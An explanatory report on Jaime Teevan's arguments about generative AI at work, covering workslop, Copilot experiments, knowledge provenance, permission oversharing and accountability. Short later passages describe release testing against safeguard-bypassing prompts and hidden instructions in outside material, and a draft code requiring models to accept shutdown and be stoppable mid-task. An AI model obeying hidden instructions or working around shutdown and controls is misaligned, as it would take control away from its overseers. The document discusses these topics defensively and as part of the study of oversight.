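# Jaime Teevan on the responsible use of generative AI in organizations

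## Who is Jaime Teevan, and what is her main argument about AI at work?

Jaime Teevan is an American computer scientist and the chief scientist of Microsoft. She became known for her research on search. Her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was about how people find information and find it again later, and she then worked on personalized search, which ranks results by what a particular user knows and tends to look for. At Microsoft Research she also studied productivity, including "microproductivity", which means breaking a large task into pieces small enough to do in a spare minute. In 2017 and 2018 she was technical adviser to Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive. After the COVID-19 pandemic she led a Microsoft research effort on how it had changed work, and she helps edit the New Future of Work report, Microsoft's survey of research on work, published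 every year since 2021.

In autumn 2022 Teevan began leading the early work on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Copilot runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write text of its own. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) write that workers use it to summarize meetings, emails and documents, to draft new emails and documents, and to retrieve information from the web or from any company file or message they have permission to open. Much of this depends on grounding, or giving the model documents, messages or transcripts on which to base its answer. Without grounding, a model can write a fluent memo about a project's budget without having access to the actual figures.

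In 2024 Teevan talked mostly about what generative AI did for individuals. At an MIT conference that year, which MIT Sloan covered in *Want to make the most of generative AI?*, she said that people felt more efficient and enjoyed work more, and that the tools spared them the "blank-page challenge". She complained that people lacked imagination and were using the technology to do familiar tasks faster. She mentioned collaboration as another thing they were failing to imagine. By 2025 collaboration had become her main subject, and she had begun to say that neglecting it was harmful. "All work is collaborative," she said in an onstage interview with the workplace publication Charter, because even a document that someone writes alone is meant to tell somebody something.

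Her argument appears most fully in UNLEASH's *Jaime Teevan* (2026), an interview and keynote report from a human-resources conference in Las Vegas. It starts from her point about collaboration. If all work is for someone else, then someone has to read, judge and act on every email, slide deck or plan. Generative AI makes these very easy to produce and makes them all look good, so readers struggle to tell strong content from weak "when it's all so beautiful and well worded". This extra work doesn't fall on the person who saved time writing. Teevan says that "everything we do as individuals has externalities", the economists' term for costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who cause them. An organization that tracks only how fast each member works will therefore overlook the extra work for readers. She warns that the biggest mistake an organization can make now is "to optimize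 for individual productivity without thinking about ...".

The argument depends on how AI-written work affects the people who have to read it. Suppose a manager saves 60 minutes by having Copilot write a memo, and sends it to eight people. If each of them needs ten minutes more than usual to work out what it means, the group has lost 20 minutes overall, even though the manager has gained an hour. If the memo is clearer than the one the manager would have written, the readers gain too. Teevan's wording allows for both outcomes. She says that "naive" use of AI for individual productivity "can" harm group productivity (what a team or organization gets done together), not that it usually does.

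She also blames the way companies build the tools. She told Charter that developers train models mainly to give the best response to one person's request, and that what group conversation the training data contains tends to be material such as congressional transcripts, which sound little like a work meeting. But she looks mostly beyond the tools for a remedy, and at UNLEASH she called on human-resources departments to redesign processes so that people share goals, context and decisions, and to settle who is accountable for what AI produces.

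### Workslop

Teevan's main example of the harm is workslop, AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so whoever receives it must correct or redo it. She told Charter that the effect is "essentially transferring the work from the creator to the receiver". She said she had contributed to the problem herself by saving Copilot drafts she hadn't reviewed, which Copilot later used as source material for its answers.

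The numbers that circulate about workslop come from a 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford University. The Stanford communication scholar Jeff Hancock and colleagues described the survey in *Harvard Business Review*. Of 1,150 full-time US employees across industries, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Teevan and nine Microsoft colleagues repeat the 40% figure in Microsoft's *New Future of Work* (2026), their summary of the latest yearly report.

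An estimated cost of $9 million a year comes from the same survey. Recipients estimated that they lost just under two hours per incident. From those estimates and the recipients' salaries, Hancock and colleagues calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. They then applied that figure to a hypothetical organization of 10,000 people. With about 41% of them affected, 4,100 people at $186 a month comes to a little over $9 million a year, or about $900 per employee across the whole workforce. UNLEASH prints the $9 million without the size of the organization, and the figure means very little without it.

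This evidence is limited because respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop and estimated the lost time from memory. The calculation also has no baseline for the time people already spent fixing colleagues' empty memos before 2022. Some of the 40% may reflect prejudice against AI use. Teevan told UNLEASH that people may rate content lower when they know AI produced it, and the Microsoft summary mentions several studies in which people judged AI users less capable even when their output was identical to other people's.

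The reported losses are also smaller than the reported gains. In the same summary, Teevan and her colleagues cite business users of AI who report saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or at least 13 hours over a month of 20 working days. At a wage of $40 an hour, the $186 loss equals less than five hours of work. These figures come from different surveys of different people, and self-reported savings deserve as much suspicion as self-reported losses. The survey of losses is decent evidence that the externality exists, but it doesn't establish that the externality is larger than the gain, which would have to be true for group productivity to fall.

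### The Copilot experiment

Better evidence comes from a randomized experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers followed for six months. Firms could buy only 300 Copilot licences each at the time, so they recruited more volunteers and nominees than they had licences and chose among them at random. About half the workers received Copilot, and the rest kept their existing tools. The researchers compared the two groups using telemetry, an automatic log of actions such as opening an email, joining a meeting or editing a document, and never saw the content of anyone's work.

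The clearest effect was on email. In the current version of the paper, from November 2025, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week in the second half of the experiment. Work outside regular hours fell by a quarter of an hour a week, or 9%. Almost nothing else changed. Workers with Copilot answered as many email threads, attended as many meetings and completed as many Word documents as the comparison group, and the time they spent in meetings and on writing did not change significantly.

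In an earlier draft, from May 2025, Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular Copilot users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% cut, and that figure still circulates. The average saving across everyone who received a licence was only 1.3 hours. They reached the larger figure by crediting the whole effect to people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, as if lighter users had saved nothing, so it probably overstates what a regular user gained.

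The pattern fits one half of Teevan's argument well, that the benefits stay with the individual when an organization hands out tools and changes nothing else. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting takes agreement from everybody in it, and the typical participant had just one close coworker with Copilot. In the May draft, Dillon and colleagues favoured this explanation over the main alternative, that Copilot made meetings more useful and teams responded by putting more into them, so that the two effects cancelled out. They reasoned that this should have changed the kinds of meetings people attended, and they saw little sign of it.

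Her other claim, that individual use harms colleagues, has less support. In the nearest thing to a direct test, the researchers also examined the close coworkers of people with Copilot for the November version and found no negative spillover on their work patterns.

It was a weak test, though. Telemetry records minutes and counts, so a coworker who spends her usual hour in Word repairing a bad draft looks the same as one who spends it writing a good one. Participants also did little of the work that produces workslop. According to the May draft, they used Copilot most in Teams, largely to summarize meetings, and less in Word than in Outlook. The average licence holder used it in 41% of weeks. The tools also dated from 2023 and 2024 and could not produce nearly as many finished-looking reports as today's can. An experiment could settle the matter by giving AI to some whole teams and not to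 others, and recording the quality of the work and the time its recipients spent on it.

In the May draft, use varied between firms from 6.3% of weeks to 75%. A worker's firm explained about a quarter of the variation in use, twice as much as the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. Teevan told UNLEASH that success with AI is as much about "systems and processes" as about the technology. The differences between firms are consistent with that, but the researchers could not see what the heavy-use firms did differently, and heavy use does not necessarily mean success.

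### Where her own figures come from

Teevan often cites two figures for Copilot's effects. She told Charter that people with Copilot create "10% more documents" and read "11% fewer emails". Both figures match early Microsoft results reported in The Decoder's *AI boosts workplace productivity but effects vary by role*. Serious Insights' *AI Collaboration Is the Work* quotes her as saying "11% less time in email" in a later keynote. The Charter version is correct, because people in the early results read 11% fewer emails but spent only 4% less time on them. The error may be Teevan's or the blog's.

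The numbers changed again in the later papers, which more carefully analyse what appears to be the same experiment. The table gives effects for everyone who received a licence, except where noted.

| Account | Emails read | Time on email | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early results, in The Decoder | 11% fewer | 4% less | 10% more created and edited |
| Dillon and colleagues, January 2025 | about 6% fewer | 7% less time reading | 4.6% more Word documents started |
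| Dillon and colleagues, November 2025 | no figure | about two hours a week less, among users | no significant change in Word documents completed |

In the January paper, which covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, regular users saw larger effects than the average licence holder. They spent 18% less time reading email and started 11.2% more Word documents. So "10% more documents" is roughly right for regular users but about double the average effect for everyone with access. The figure also refers to documents started, and the number finished stayed flat in the most recent analysis.

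Teevan uses the document figure even though she told Charter that counting documents repeats the old mistake of judging programmers by their lines of code, which only taught them to write more code that nobody needed. By that reasoning, a rise in documents could be a gain or just more workslop, and you can't tell which from the count alone. Her employer, Microsoft, has been less careful. In its *AI Data Drop*, a post on interim results from 6,317 employees, Microsoft highlights a law firm where the creation of Word documents rose 58%, and it advises leaders to encourage usage. Across the whole sample, people with Copilot read an average of six fewer emails a week.

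Evidence from a customer is even less encouraging. Britain's Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest at random. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, the evaluators found staff largely satisfied but no evidence of productivity gains. One would expect this result if Copilot helped individuals without increasing the department's output, or if people simply liked the tool.

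### AI in teams

All of this concerns individuals who use AI near other people. Teevan's larger hope is for groups that use it together, but the evidence for that is thin. In the Microsoft summary, she and her co-signers write that teams using AI "often underperform, even relative to an individual using AI". They blame the systems' design, because developers have built them for single users. If the finding holds, it is a serious problem for her advice, because moving from individual to shared use would at first worsen performance. But the summary gives no task, sample size or margin for the claim, so it is hard to know how widely it applies.

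The Copilot experiment adds only a little evidence. In the May draft, Dillon and colleagues split participants by how many of their close coworkers also had Copilot. They expected shared work to change more where more coworkers had it, but found no significant differences. Even in the group with more access, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so the experiment included hardly any teams in which everyone could use it.

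Teevan told Charter that some people, for example, have stopped dividing a document into sections for each to write alone. Instead, they meet to discuss the subject and have Copilot produce a draft from the conversation. A team at the materials company Dow wrote technical white papers this way, according to Microsoft's post on the interim results. Brandon Toyzan, a member of the team, said that a 30-minute conversation now replaces hours of back-and-forth. People who would otherwise have received a colleague's draft without context are present when its content is worked out, which removes at least one cause of workslop. However, the Dow example is one team's account, and Microsoft chose it to promote a product.

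## How should an organization manage the knowledge its AI draws on?

When a team has Copilot write a draft from a conversation, as the Dow team did, the transcript becomes a source for the model, and so does the draft once somebody saves it. Teevan thinks nearly everything an organization records now becomes a source in this way. "The entire data estate of an organization essentially becomes grounding material," she said in 2024 on Microsoft's WorkLab podcast. A data estate is all the data an organization holds.

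Teevan argues that people pay too much attention to the model and too little to its context, which she said is "at least as important". The context includes the user's instruction, the conversation so far, and any grounding material. She offered no measurement to support the comparison, but the practical point doesn't depend on one. Copilot can answer a question about spending correctly if it has this quarter's budget, but with last year's it will give an equally fluent wrong answer. Most organizations can't do much about the model, but they do control the state of their files.

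### From documents to dialogue

Files hold only part of this knowledge. In *From One to Many*, an essay introducing Microsoft's research on collaboration, Teevan writes that knowledge work is becoming conversational. Teams work things out in brainstorms, chats and meetings, and AI turns the talk into "persistent memory". Serious Insights quotes her as saying in a keynote that people now create and store knowledge in "chat histories, meeting transcripts, and conversations" as well as in formal documents.

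The reason a company rejected a supplier, for example, may exist only in what three people said on a call. A new employee who can ask Copilot about that call doesn't have to find them. Teevan told WorkLab that she uses Copilot to catch up when she joins a meeting late, and that people can still ask it questions about a meeting that has ended.

Conversation is a messier source than a document because people guess, joke and change their minds. Suppose an engineer remarks that the product could "probably" ship in March, and the summary lists March as the ship date. Two weeks later the team settles on May in a chat. Someone who asks Copilot for the date could get either month, and an answer of "March" wouldn't show that the date was one engineer's guess. Teevan writes in the essay that new knowledge systems must "track evolving intent" and "preserve epistemic provenance". Provenance is the record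 of where information came from and who or what produced it, and "epistemic" presumably adds how that person knew. She presents both as problems researchers still need to solve.

A saved summary doesn't solve the problem. Teevan told WorkLab that summarization on its own is "almost never that useful", because two people who agree on what happened in a meeting may still need different things from it. Anyone who wants something the summary left out has to go back to the transcript, if it still exists.

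### The unread draft

Teevan illustrates why provenance matters with her own habit of saving Copilot drafts unreviewed. The draft she described to Charter pulls together everything she has written about the future of work. Once saved, it "becomes truth in my corpus", even if she never sends it to anyone. A colleague has to clean up ordinary workslop, but Teevan may have to clean up after this draft herself, months later.

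She didn't describe a particular error that came back to her this way, but it could happen. For example, a manager with the same habit might have old notes that mention that a team of 12 tried meeting-free Fridays and liked them.

1. The manager asks Copilot to combine her notes. The draft states that meeting-free Fridays cut overtime by 20%, a figure that appears nowhere in the notes.
2. She saves the draft without reading it. It now sits in her folder, under her name, next to notes she wrote herself.
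3. Two months later she asks Copilot for evidence on meeting-free days. Copilot finds the draft and answers "20%", with a citation. She opens the cited file, sees the figure there and is satisfied.
4. She puts the figure in a briefing, and a colleague copies it into a proposal. Copilot can now find three files that agree.

The easiest remedy is for the manager to review the draft at step 2 and compare the figure with her original note. Reading only for style wouldn't catch the error, because the sentence is plausible. If she has no time to review the draft, a provenance label could still stop the error at step 3 by recording that Copilot wrote the file, which notes it used, and that nobody has checked it. Copilot could then leave the file out of its answers or add a warning, and the list of notes would lead the manager back to the original, which has no figure. By step 4, deleting the draft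 would no longer be enough, because the briefing and the proposal would remain, both with a human author's name on them.

The usual advice about checking citations fails in this case. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* tells users to review the sources and confirm critical details before they share an answer or act on it. The manager does open the source, but she would also have to check where the number in it came from.

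Provenance labels could work like Microsoft's existing sensitivity labels. Organizations can attach labels such as "Confidential" to their files, and since July 2026 any file that Copilot generates inherits the highest label among the data it used. In *Copilot Created the Document*, the IT consultant Kusenberg (2026) describes a test with invented data about a company acquisition. Copilot turned a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a Word report, and the report inherited that label although Kusenberg never opened the label menu.

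A sensitivity label records how secret something is, not whether it is true. Still, an "unchecked" label could follow the same rule, so that a document built on one unchecked source stays unchecked until somebody reviews it. But most files could soon have the label, and people could stop noticing it, so it would have to affect which files Copilot uses, not just appear at the top of the page.

### Old permissions, faster search

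According to Microsoft, each employee's Copilot draws on only the part of what Teevan calls the "entire data estate" that the employee already has permission to view. Two employees with access to different files may therefore get different answers to the same question.

This reproduces a company's existing access rules, including the mistakes in them. John (2026) explains in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that employees can often open far more than anyone intended. Somebody may have shared a site with the whole company, created a public link, or added a large group that nobody has reviewed in years.

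John's example is a comedy sketch from December 2026. An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. It finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The same thing can happen in a real organization. If someone in human resources saves such a file on a site that all staff can open, an employee like Brenda already has permission to read it. Before Copilot, she would have had to suspect that the file existed and look for it, but now she can come across it just by asking for help with her goals.

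Michael Bargury of the security startup Zenity told John that companies had relied on "enough friction" to deter curious employees, and that AI agents don't get tired of searching. He said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells protection against such leaks, and the article gives no details of the cases. But Microsoft, which has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, describes oversharing in its deployment guide as one of the most common risks for organizations that introduce Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. The survey comes from CoreView, another vendor in the field, so the exact share deserves some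 caution.

The most direct fix is to correct the permissions. Microsoft's tools for SharePoint, its system for storing and sharing company files, include reports on who can open what. An administrator can then start an access review, which Microsoft says prompts each site's owner to clean up its permissions. For especially sensitive sites, the administrator can restrict access to one named group, which Microsoft says overrides any earlier permission or shared link. Either measure would have worked in Brenda's case if somebody had taken it before she asked. The same tools can archive unused sites, which also removes some of the outdated files that lead to outdated answers.

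Sensitivity labels work on individual files and emails. A label can encrypt a file so that some people can read it but not copy text from it. Copilot won't summarize the file for those people and will at most link to it. Administrators can also write data loss prevention rules that prevent Copilot from processing anything with a certain label. Retention rules limit how long material is kept and can also cover employees' exchanges with Copilot.

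These protections sometimes fail. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarize emails labelled confidential, despite data loss prevention rules meant to block it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* and John both report that the error affected messages in the Sent and Drafts folders. Microsoft said it had addressed the issue. The folders were the users' own, so this error would not by itself have shown anyone a colleague's mail. Administrators still have good reason to test their rules on dummy emails instead of assuming that a rule works because they have switched it on.

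Protection is weakest for the conversational material that Teevan wants organizations to use more. In a list of Copilot's limitations, Microsoft says that Copilot doesn't recognize the sensitivity labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. If it summarizes a confidential chat, the summary has no label, and neither does a document that someone makes from it. Microsoft may have fixed this since it wrote the list, but a company should find out before it uses its chats as a knowledge base.

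Shared use of AI creates a further difficulty because permissions belong to individuals. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions inside a Teams channel, where every member can see the reply. It checks only the permissions of the person who asks, so it may summarize a file that other members can't open. Microsoft warns that person of the risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. A stricter agent could use only what every member can read, but then adding one junior member to a channel would make its answers worse for everybody.

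Through UNLEASH, Teevan advised human-resources departments that decisions and their context should be "shared, not siloed", but nearly every control above creates some kind of silo. A company can follow her advice and keep the controls to some extent. For example, it can tell everyone which supplier it chose, and why, without sharing the rival bids. A planned layoff is harder because the decision itself has to stay secret for some weeks.

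### Keeping records of meetings

Recording more conversation gives Copilot more to work with, but it also affects the people who are talking. Teevan doesn't discuss consent, monitoring, retention or candour in the published WorkLab, Charter and UNLEASH interviews or in her essay. She had a chance to do so on 1 October 2026, in a half-hour session at the EmTech conference. The programme entry, MIT Technology Review's *The Adaptive Workplace*, advertised a discussion of how institutional knowledge may evolve and how leaders can preserve expertise. No account of what she said there has turned up.

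Much therefore depends on how each organization sets up its tools. Microsoft (2024) introduced an optional policy that organizations can apply to make Teams ask every participant for explicit consent before it uses their audio and video for transcription, recording or Copilot. A similar setting for one-to-one calls is off by default, according to Microsoft's *New policy setting to require explicit consent for recording and transcription*. When it is on, Teams disables the other person's microphone, camera and screen sharing until they agree. An employee whose manager starts a transcript then has little choice, because they can't speak on the call until they consent.

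Teevan told WorkLab that people can ask Copilot "really dumb questions" because the model won't think they are stupid. Other participants in a meeting can't see those questions, but the employer often can, since Microsoft states that Copilot Chat logs prompts and responses and that IT administrators can view them. However, Microsoft lists as a limitation that the audit log doesn't capture when someone uses Copilot in Teams to refer to a transcript, so a speaker couldn't find out from that log who had been searching their remarks.

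All this could make people less frank. According to Microsoft, a participant can ask Copilot during a meeting who said what and where people disagree. Someone who knows this may not want to call the director's plan a mistake, particularly if the transcript will be kept for years. This is an inference, not a research finding, and some people may speak more carefully without holding anything back. But if it is right, it weakens the case for Teevan's proposal, because frank discussion would move out of transcribed meetings and Copilot would draw on the official reasons for a decision instead of the real ones.

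Short retention periods reduce the exposure. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, automatically deletes its Teams recordings and transcripts after 21 days and its Copilot prompts and responses after seven. But deletion also makes it harder to trace where information came from. After 21 days, nobody at the regulator can check a doubtful line in a meeting summary against the recording or transcript.

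Microsoft goes further with a feature, scheduled for October 2026, that summarizes a meeting without saving a transcript or recording. itelio's *Microsoft Teams* (2026) reproduces the notice, which says the feature is meant for companies whose policies forbid keeping them. The summary stays in the organizer's storage for 120 days by default, and Copilot users who attended can read it. If it attributes a promise to the wrong person, attendees have only their memories to check it against. The notice also contradicts itself on whether ordinary participants can switch the feature off.

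An organization can avoid some of this conflict by deciding what it needs to keep from each meeting. In Teams, organizers can save a transcript, run Copilot only during the meeting, or turn Copilot off, unless an administrator has fixed the setting. A project team might use Copilot during a discussion without keeping a transcript. Before leaving, the participants could approve a short note recording the decision, the reasons for it and who supplied each important fact. Colleagues could then trace the decision to a person without being able to search everything that person said. Someone would have to spend five minutes writing the note, and it would leave out the asides and half-formed ideas that make conversation valuable to Teevan.

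## Who checks what AI produces, and who answers for its mistakes?

Teevan wants somebody to be answerable for whatever AI produces, just as the people in a meeting are answerable for the note they approve of their decisions. A colleague who later finds a mistake in the note knows whom to ask. "You can't fundamentally hold the model responsible for what it does," she told UNLEASH. "Accountability lives with humans." A model can't lose its job or pay damages, so blaming it leaves nobody with a duty to fix the mistake.

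Teevan asks leaders to "model good behaviour" by talking openly about their own use of AI. They can admit that they are experimenting and don't have all the answers, as long as they add that this "doesn't mean I'm not responsible for the content". Openness also helps with checking, since a reader who knows that Copilot wrote the figures section can look at it more closely. People will only be open if they don't expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, so she also wants "a safe space" for such admissions.

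Teevan doesn't explain in the interview how human-resources departments should divide accountability when several people handle the same document. Suppose an analyst has Copilot draft a sales forecast, a manager approves it and a director presents it to the board. Each may assume one of the others checked the numbers. A company could avoid this by making one person responsible for checking each document and giving that person time to do it.

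### Tool or collaborator?

Checking matters more with language models than with older software. On the Microsoft podcast *Ideas*, recorded with Butler and colleagues, Teevan pointed out that people's earlier dealings with computers were deterministic, while language models are not. A spreadsheet formula gives the same total every time from the same cells, so someone who has tested it can rely on it. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. The same request can therefore get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time, so approving one answer is little evidence that the next will be right. Removing the randomness would make the answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

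Because models behave this way, people often compare them to a colleague. Teevan finds it "useful to think of AI as a collaborator", since this helps people stop expecting it to follow instructions exactly. But she wonders whether the human metaphor "limits our imagination", because no colleague can quickly combine what thousands of people have said. She said she didn't yet have a better metaphor.

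Her guests had some evidence for the metaphor. Jenna Butler and her colleagues interviewed software developers who shared a team, a codebase and a manager but differed in how much they used AI. The heavy users tended to see it as a collaborator, and when it failed they tried a new prompt or gave it more context. Those who saw it as a tool assumed it had a fixed purpose and used it only for that. This doesn't show that the metaphor made the difference, because people may start to call AI a collaborator after getting good results. Rebecca Janssen described a more direct comparison, in which one group's training presented AI as a collaborator and another's focused on its technical capabilities. The first group had a better experience and "different outcomes", though she didn't say what the outcomes were.

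Teevan's doubt is about imagination, but the metaphor also affects accountability. A model can't share the blame for a joint report the way a human collaborator does. Butler said the developers who persisted thought "maybe it's me" when the AI failed. That attitude helps them get more out of the product, but it also makes them more likely to excuse its faults. Jake Hofman, another guest, compares AI to a student or intern who has a lot of expertise but sometimes gets things wrong. This comparison fits Teevan's position better, because a supervisor normally checks an intern's work and answers for it.

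### Can people do the checking?

In 2025 researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each, they said whether they had thought critically and how much effort that took compared with working without AI. People more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) summarizes what appears to be this survey and links AI use with "reduced perceived enactment of critical thinking".

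The survey recorded people's own perceptions, and someone who accepts a wrong answer without noticing can't report it. The researchers didn't count mistakes in anyone's work. The survey also can't establish that AI caused the drop, and thinking less is sensible for some tasks, such as a lunch invitation. Still, the pattern is awkward for Teevan's position, because a new employee who trusts Copilot and doubts her own judgement is likely to check least, but under a rule of human accountability she answers for the result.

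People who do check AI output can lose the time it saved them. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) analyses hour-long interviews with 27 of the 300 participants in a six-month trial at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Only six of the 27 said that Copilot had met their expectations. Many found it useful for meeting summaries and emails, but verifying and correcting its output often offset the time saved. One found that a task "took longer than just doing things manually". Checking was easier where Copilot cited its sources, as in meeting summaries, than where it wrote new text without explanation. One participant described thinking in a meeting, "Oh, Copilot will get it", and then realizing they should have taken notes.

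None of this measures how many minutes checking takes. The IT staff who ran the trial also conducted the interviews, so some participants may have been more polite about the tool. Copilot has also changed a lot since 2024.

Staff surveyed at Fraunhofer, a German research organization, gave a more favourable account. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues, 2026) reports 106 responses from late 2024 and 90 from spring 2025, on a scale from -3 to +3. Average ratings of output quality were mildly positive, from 0.26 among scientists in the first round to 0.92 among administrators in the second. Respondents strongly disagreed that incorrect output caused harm, with averages between -2.3 and -2.5. Under a fifth of the 550 licence holders answered each time, and people who like the technology may have been more likely to reply.

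The two studies are compatible, because wrong output does little harm if users catch it, and catching it takes the time that the CSIRO staff complained about. But the Fraunhofer respondents could only report harm they knew of, which would leave out a wrong figure that a colleague discovered later.

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. Copilot drafts it in five minutes, but one draft in four is so poor that the employee has to start again, which adds an average of 15 minutes per report. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average total is 45 minutes, and Copilot saves 15. If checking takes 40 minutes, Copilot saves nothing. An employee who skips the check appears to save 55 minutes every time, so a company that rewards speed will reward the people who don't check.

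Butler says software engineers already face that pressure. Some told her team that their bosses expected more output after introducing AI, but that nobody had shown them how to achieve it. They kept their old methods and worked harder. Employees in that position are unlikely to spend 40 minutes checking a draft.

Longer tasks make checking even harder. Microsoft Research's *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us* (2026) is a podcast episode about Jennifer Neville's work on "surprising failures" that make it hard for AI to handle complexity. Surprising failures are especially hard to catch because people check most carefully where they expect mistakes. If an agent uses last year's exchange rate early in a 40-step task, it may do every later step correctly and still deliver a wrong total. A person who reads only the final report has little reason to suspect the exchange rate.

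Companies can have a second model do some of the checking, but Microsoft acknowledges in the transparency report that its researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations where one AI system judges another.

### What Microsoft checks before a release

Microsoft's own duties begin with the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for assessing and releasing AI systems. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and has just rebuilt the standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), some requirements always apply and others apply only in particular scenarios. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including Copilot. A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public.

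A product team first identifies the risks of its system. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says its Responsible AI Impact Assessment includes guidance on unsupported uses, such as foreseeable uses that the system wasn't designed or evaluated for. The team then measures the risks, adds safeguards and submits the results for review before release.

Some systems also need a Sensitive Use review, which involves the company's Office of Responsible AI. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

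- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. These numbers don't measure how often a review changed a product.

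Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, went through a Sensitive Use review because it acts on the user's behalf. The main risks were harmful content, inaccurate results, prompts written to bypass its safeguards, and hidden instructions in outside material. The product team tested for these and added safeguards. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and more widely in June. It also published an application card, a document for customers about the agent's capabilities, limits and intended uses.

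Users oversee Cowork largely by approving its actions. The agent must ask before it sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Someone who writes "draft the updates and send them" may therefore have approved emails that don't exist yet. Even when Cowork asks, a user facing the thirtieth request of the day may click "approve" without reading it, in which case the approval records who is accountable but doesn't make the email more likely to be right.

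Two recent proposals go further by restricting the models themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

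In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed that companies treat advanced models as they would any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Security teams use "insider risk" for the danger from people who already have legitimate access. The comparison is apt because, as Hofman told Teevan, people sometimes give their agents "all permissions". Like "collaborator", "insider" is a human metaphor, but it encourages people to supervise a model rather than trust it as they would a collaborator.

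Both proposals would help most when an agent does something visibly wrong. They do little about a plausible but wrong number in a memo, because people have no reason to stop a task that seems to be going well.

### Effects on the people who use it

The Standard mainly concerns a system and the harm it could do, while productivity research studies how people's work changes once they have the system. Suppose an assistant resists attacks and writes accurate, harmless memos that are twice as long as they need to be. It could pass the kinds of tests that Cowork faced and still waste five minutes of every reader's time. The criteria for a Sensitive Use review don't cover that lost time or ordinary workslop.

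The Standard partly addresses reliance. Under the Deployer Chapter, teams "may consider" how an application could shift workflows or roles, and deployments involve safeguards against inappropriate reliance. But this chapter currently applies only to third-party applications, so it doesn't govern Copilot. Microsoft says it follows consistent practices when its own staff use its products. In one example it gives, its human-resources department handles 20% more cases with Copilot, and advisers must review and finalize each response. Microsoft doesn't report how long advisers spend correcting drafts, so readers can't judge whether the review is working.

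The team behind Ask Microsoft, a customer-service agent on the company's websites, halts deployment if the agent falls short in automated tests of safety and of whether its answers match their sources. These tests don't measure how the answers affect the people who receive them. Microsoft does not appear to have said that a finding about overreliance or added work has blocked, delayed or changed a release. Such findings can have a slower influence, because Microsoft says lessons from deployment help shape updates to the Standard.

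Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy already sets formal requirements to limit one way AI can affect people. The policy covers AI that holds open-ended conversations and remembers users. It requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and sets boundaries to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled. Similar requirements could address overreliance at work.

In *Advancing transparency* (2024), Microsoft researchers wrote that accuracy alone is not an adequate measure, and that assessments of productivity tools should also capture what is valuable to the user. Hofman told Teevan that researchers can measure effects on people "somewhat well" in a laboratory or a targeted field experiment, but that doing so at scale in a large company's products is a "really hard research challenge". He expects the solution to combine automatic usage data with surveys. He also said that leaders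 have to make this measurement a priority, because product teams are under so much pressure to build and ship products.

Microsoft can't easily monitor these effects for every user, for the reason Hofman gives, but it could still run a smaller test before a general release. A limited group of customers had Cowork for about two months or more. In a period like that, a team could plant known errors in some practice tasks, count how many users catch them, and time how long the checking takes. If most users missed the errors, the team could change the design before millions of people had the product.

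### Who carries the burden?

This makes "accountability lives with humans" less reassuring than it sounds. Microsoft designs Copilot, chooses its default settings and can study its failures across many customers, while an employee sees one fluent answer at a time. If the employee takes the blame for every error, Microsoft has less reason to prevent future errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

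Many of the CSIRO interviewees had already accepted the blame. "I should be accountable for not checking the result," one said. Another pointed to the organization instead: "if governance controls are not strong enough, then... people make mistakes."

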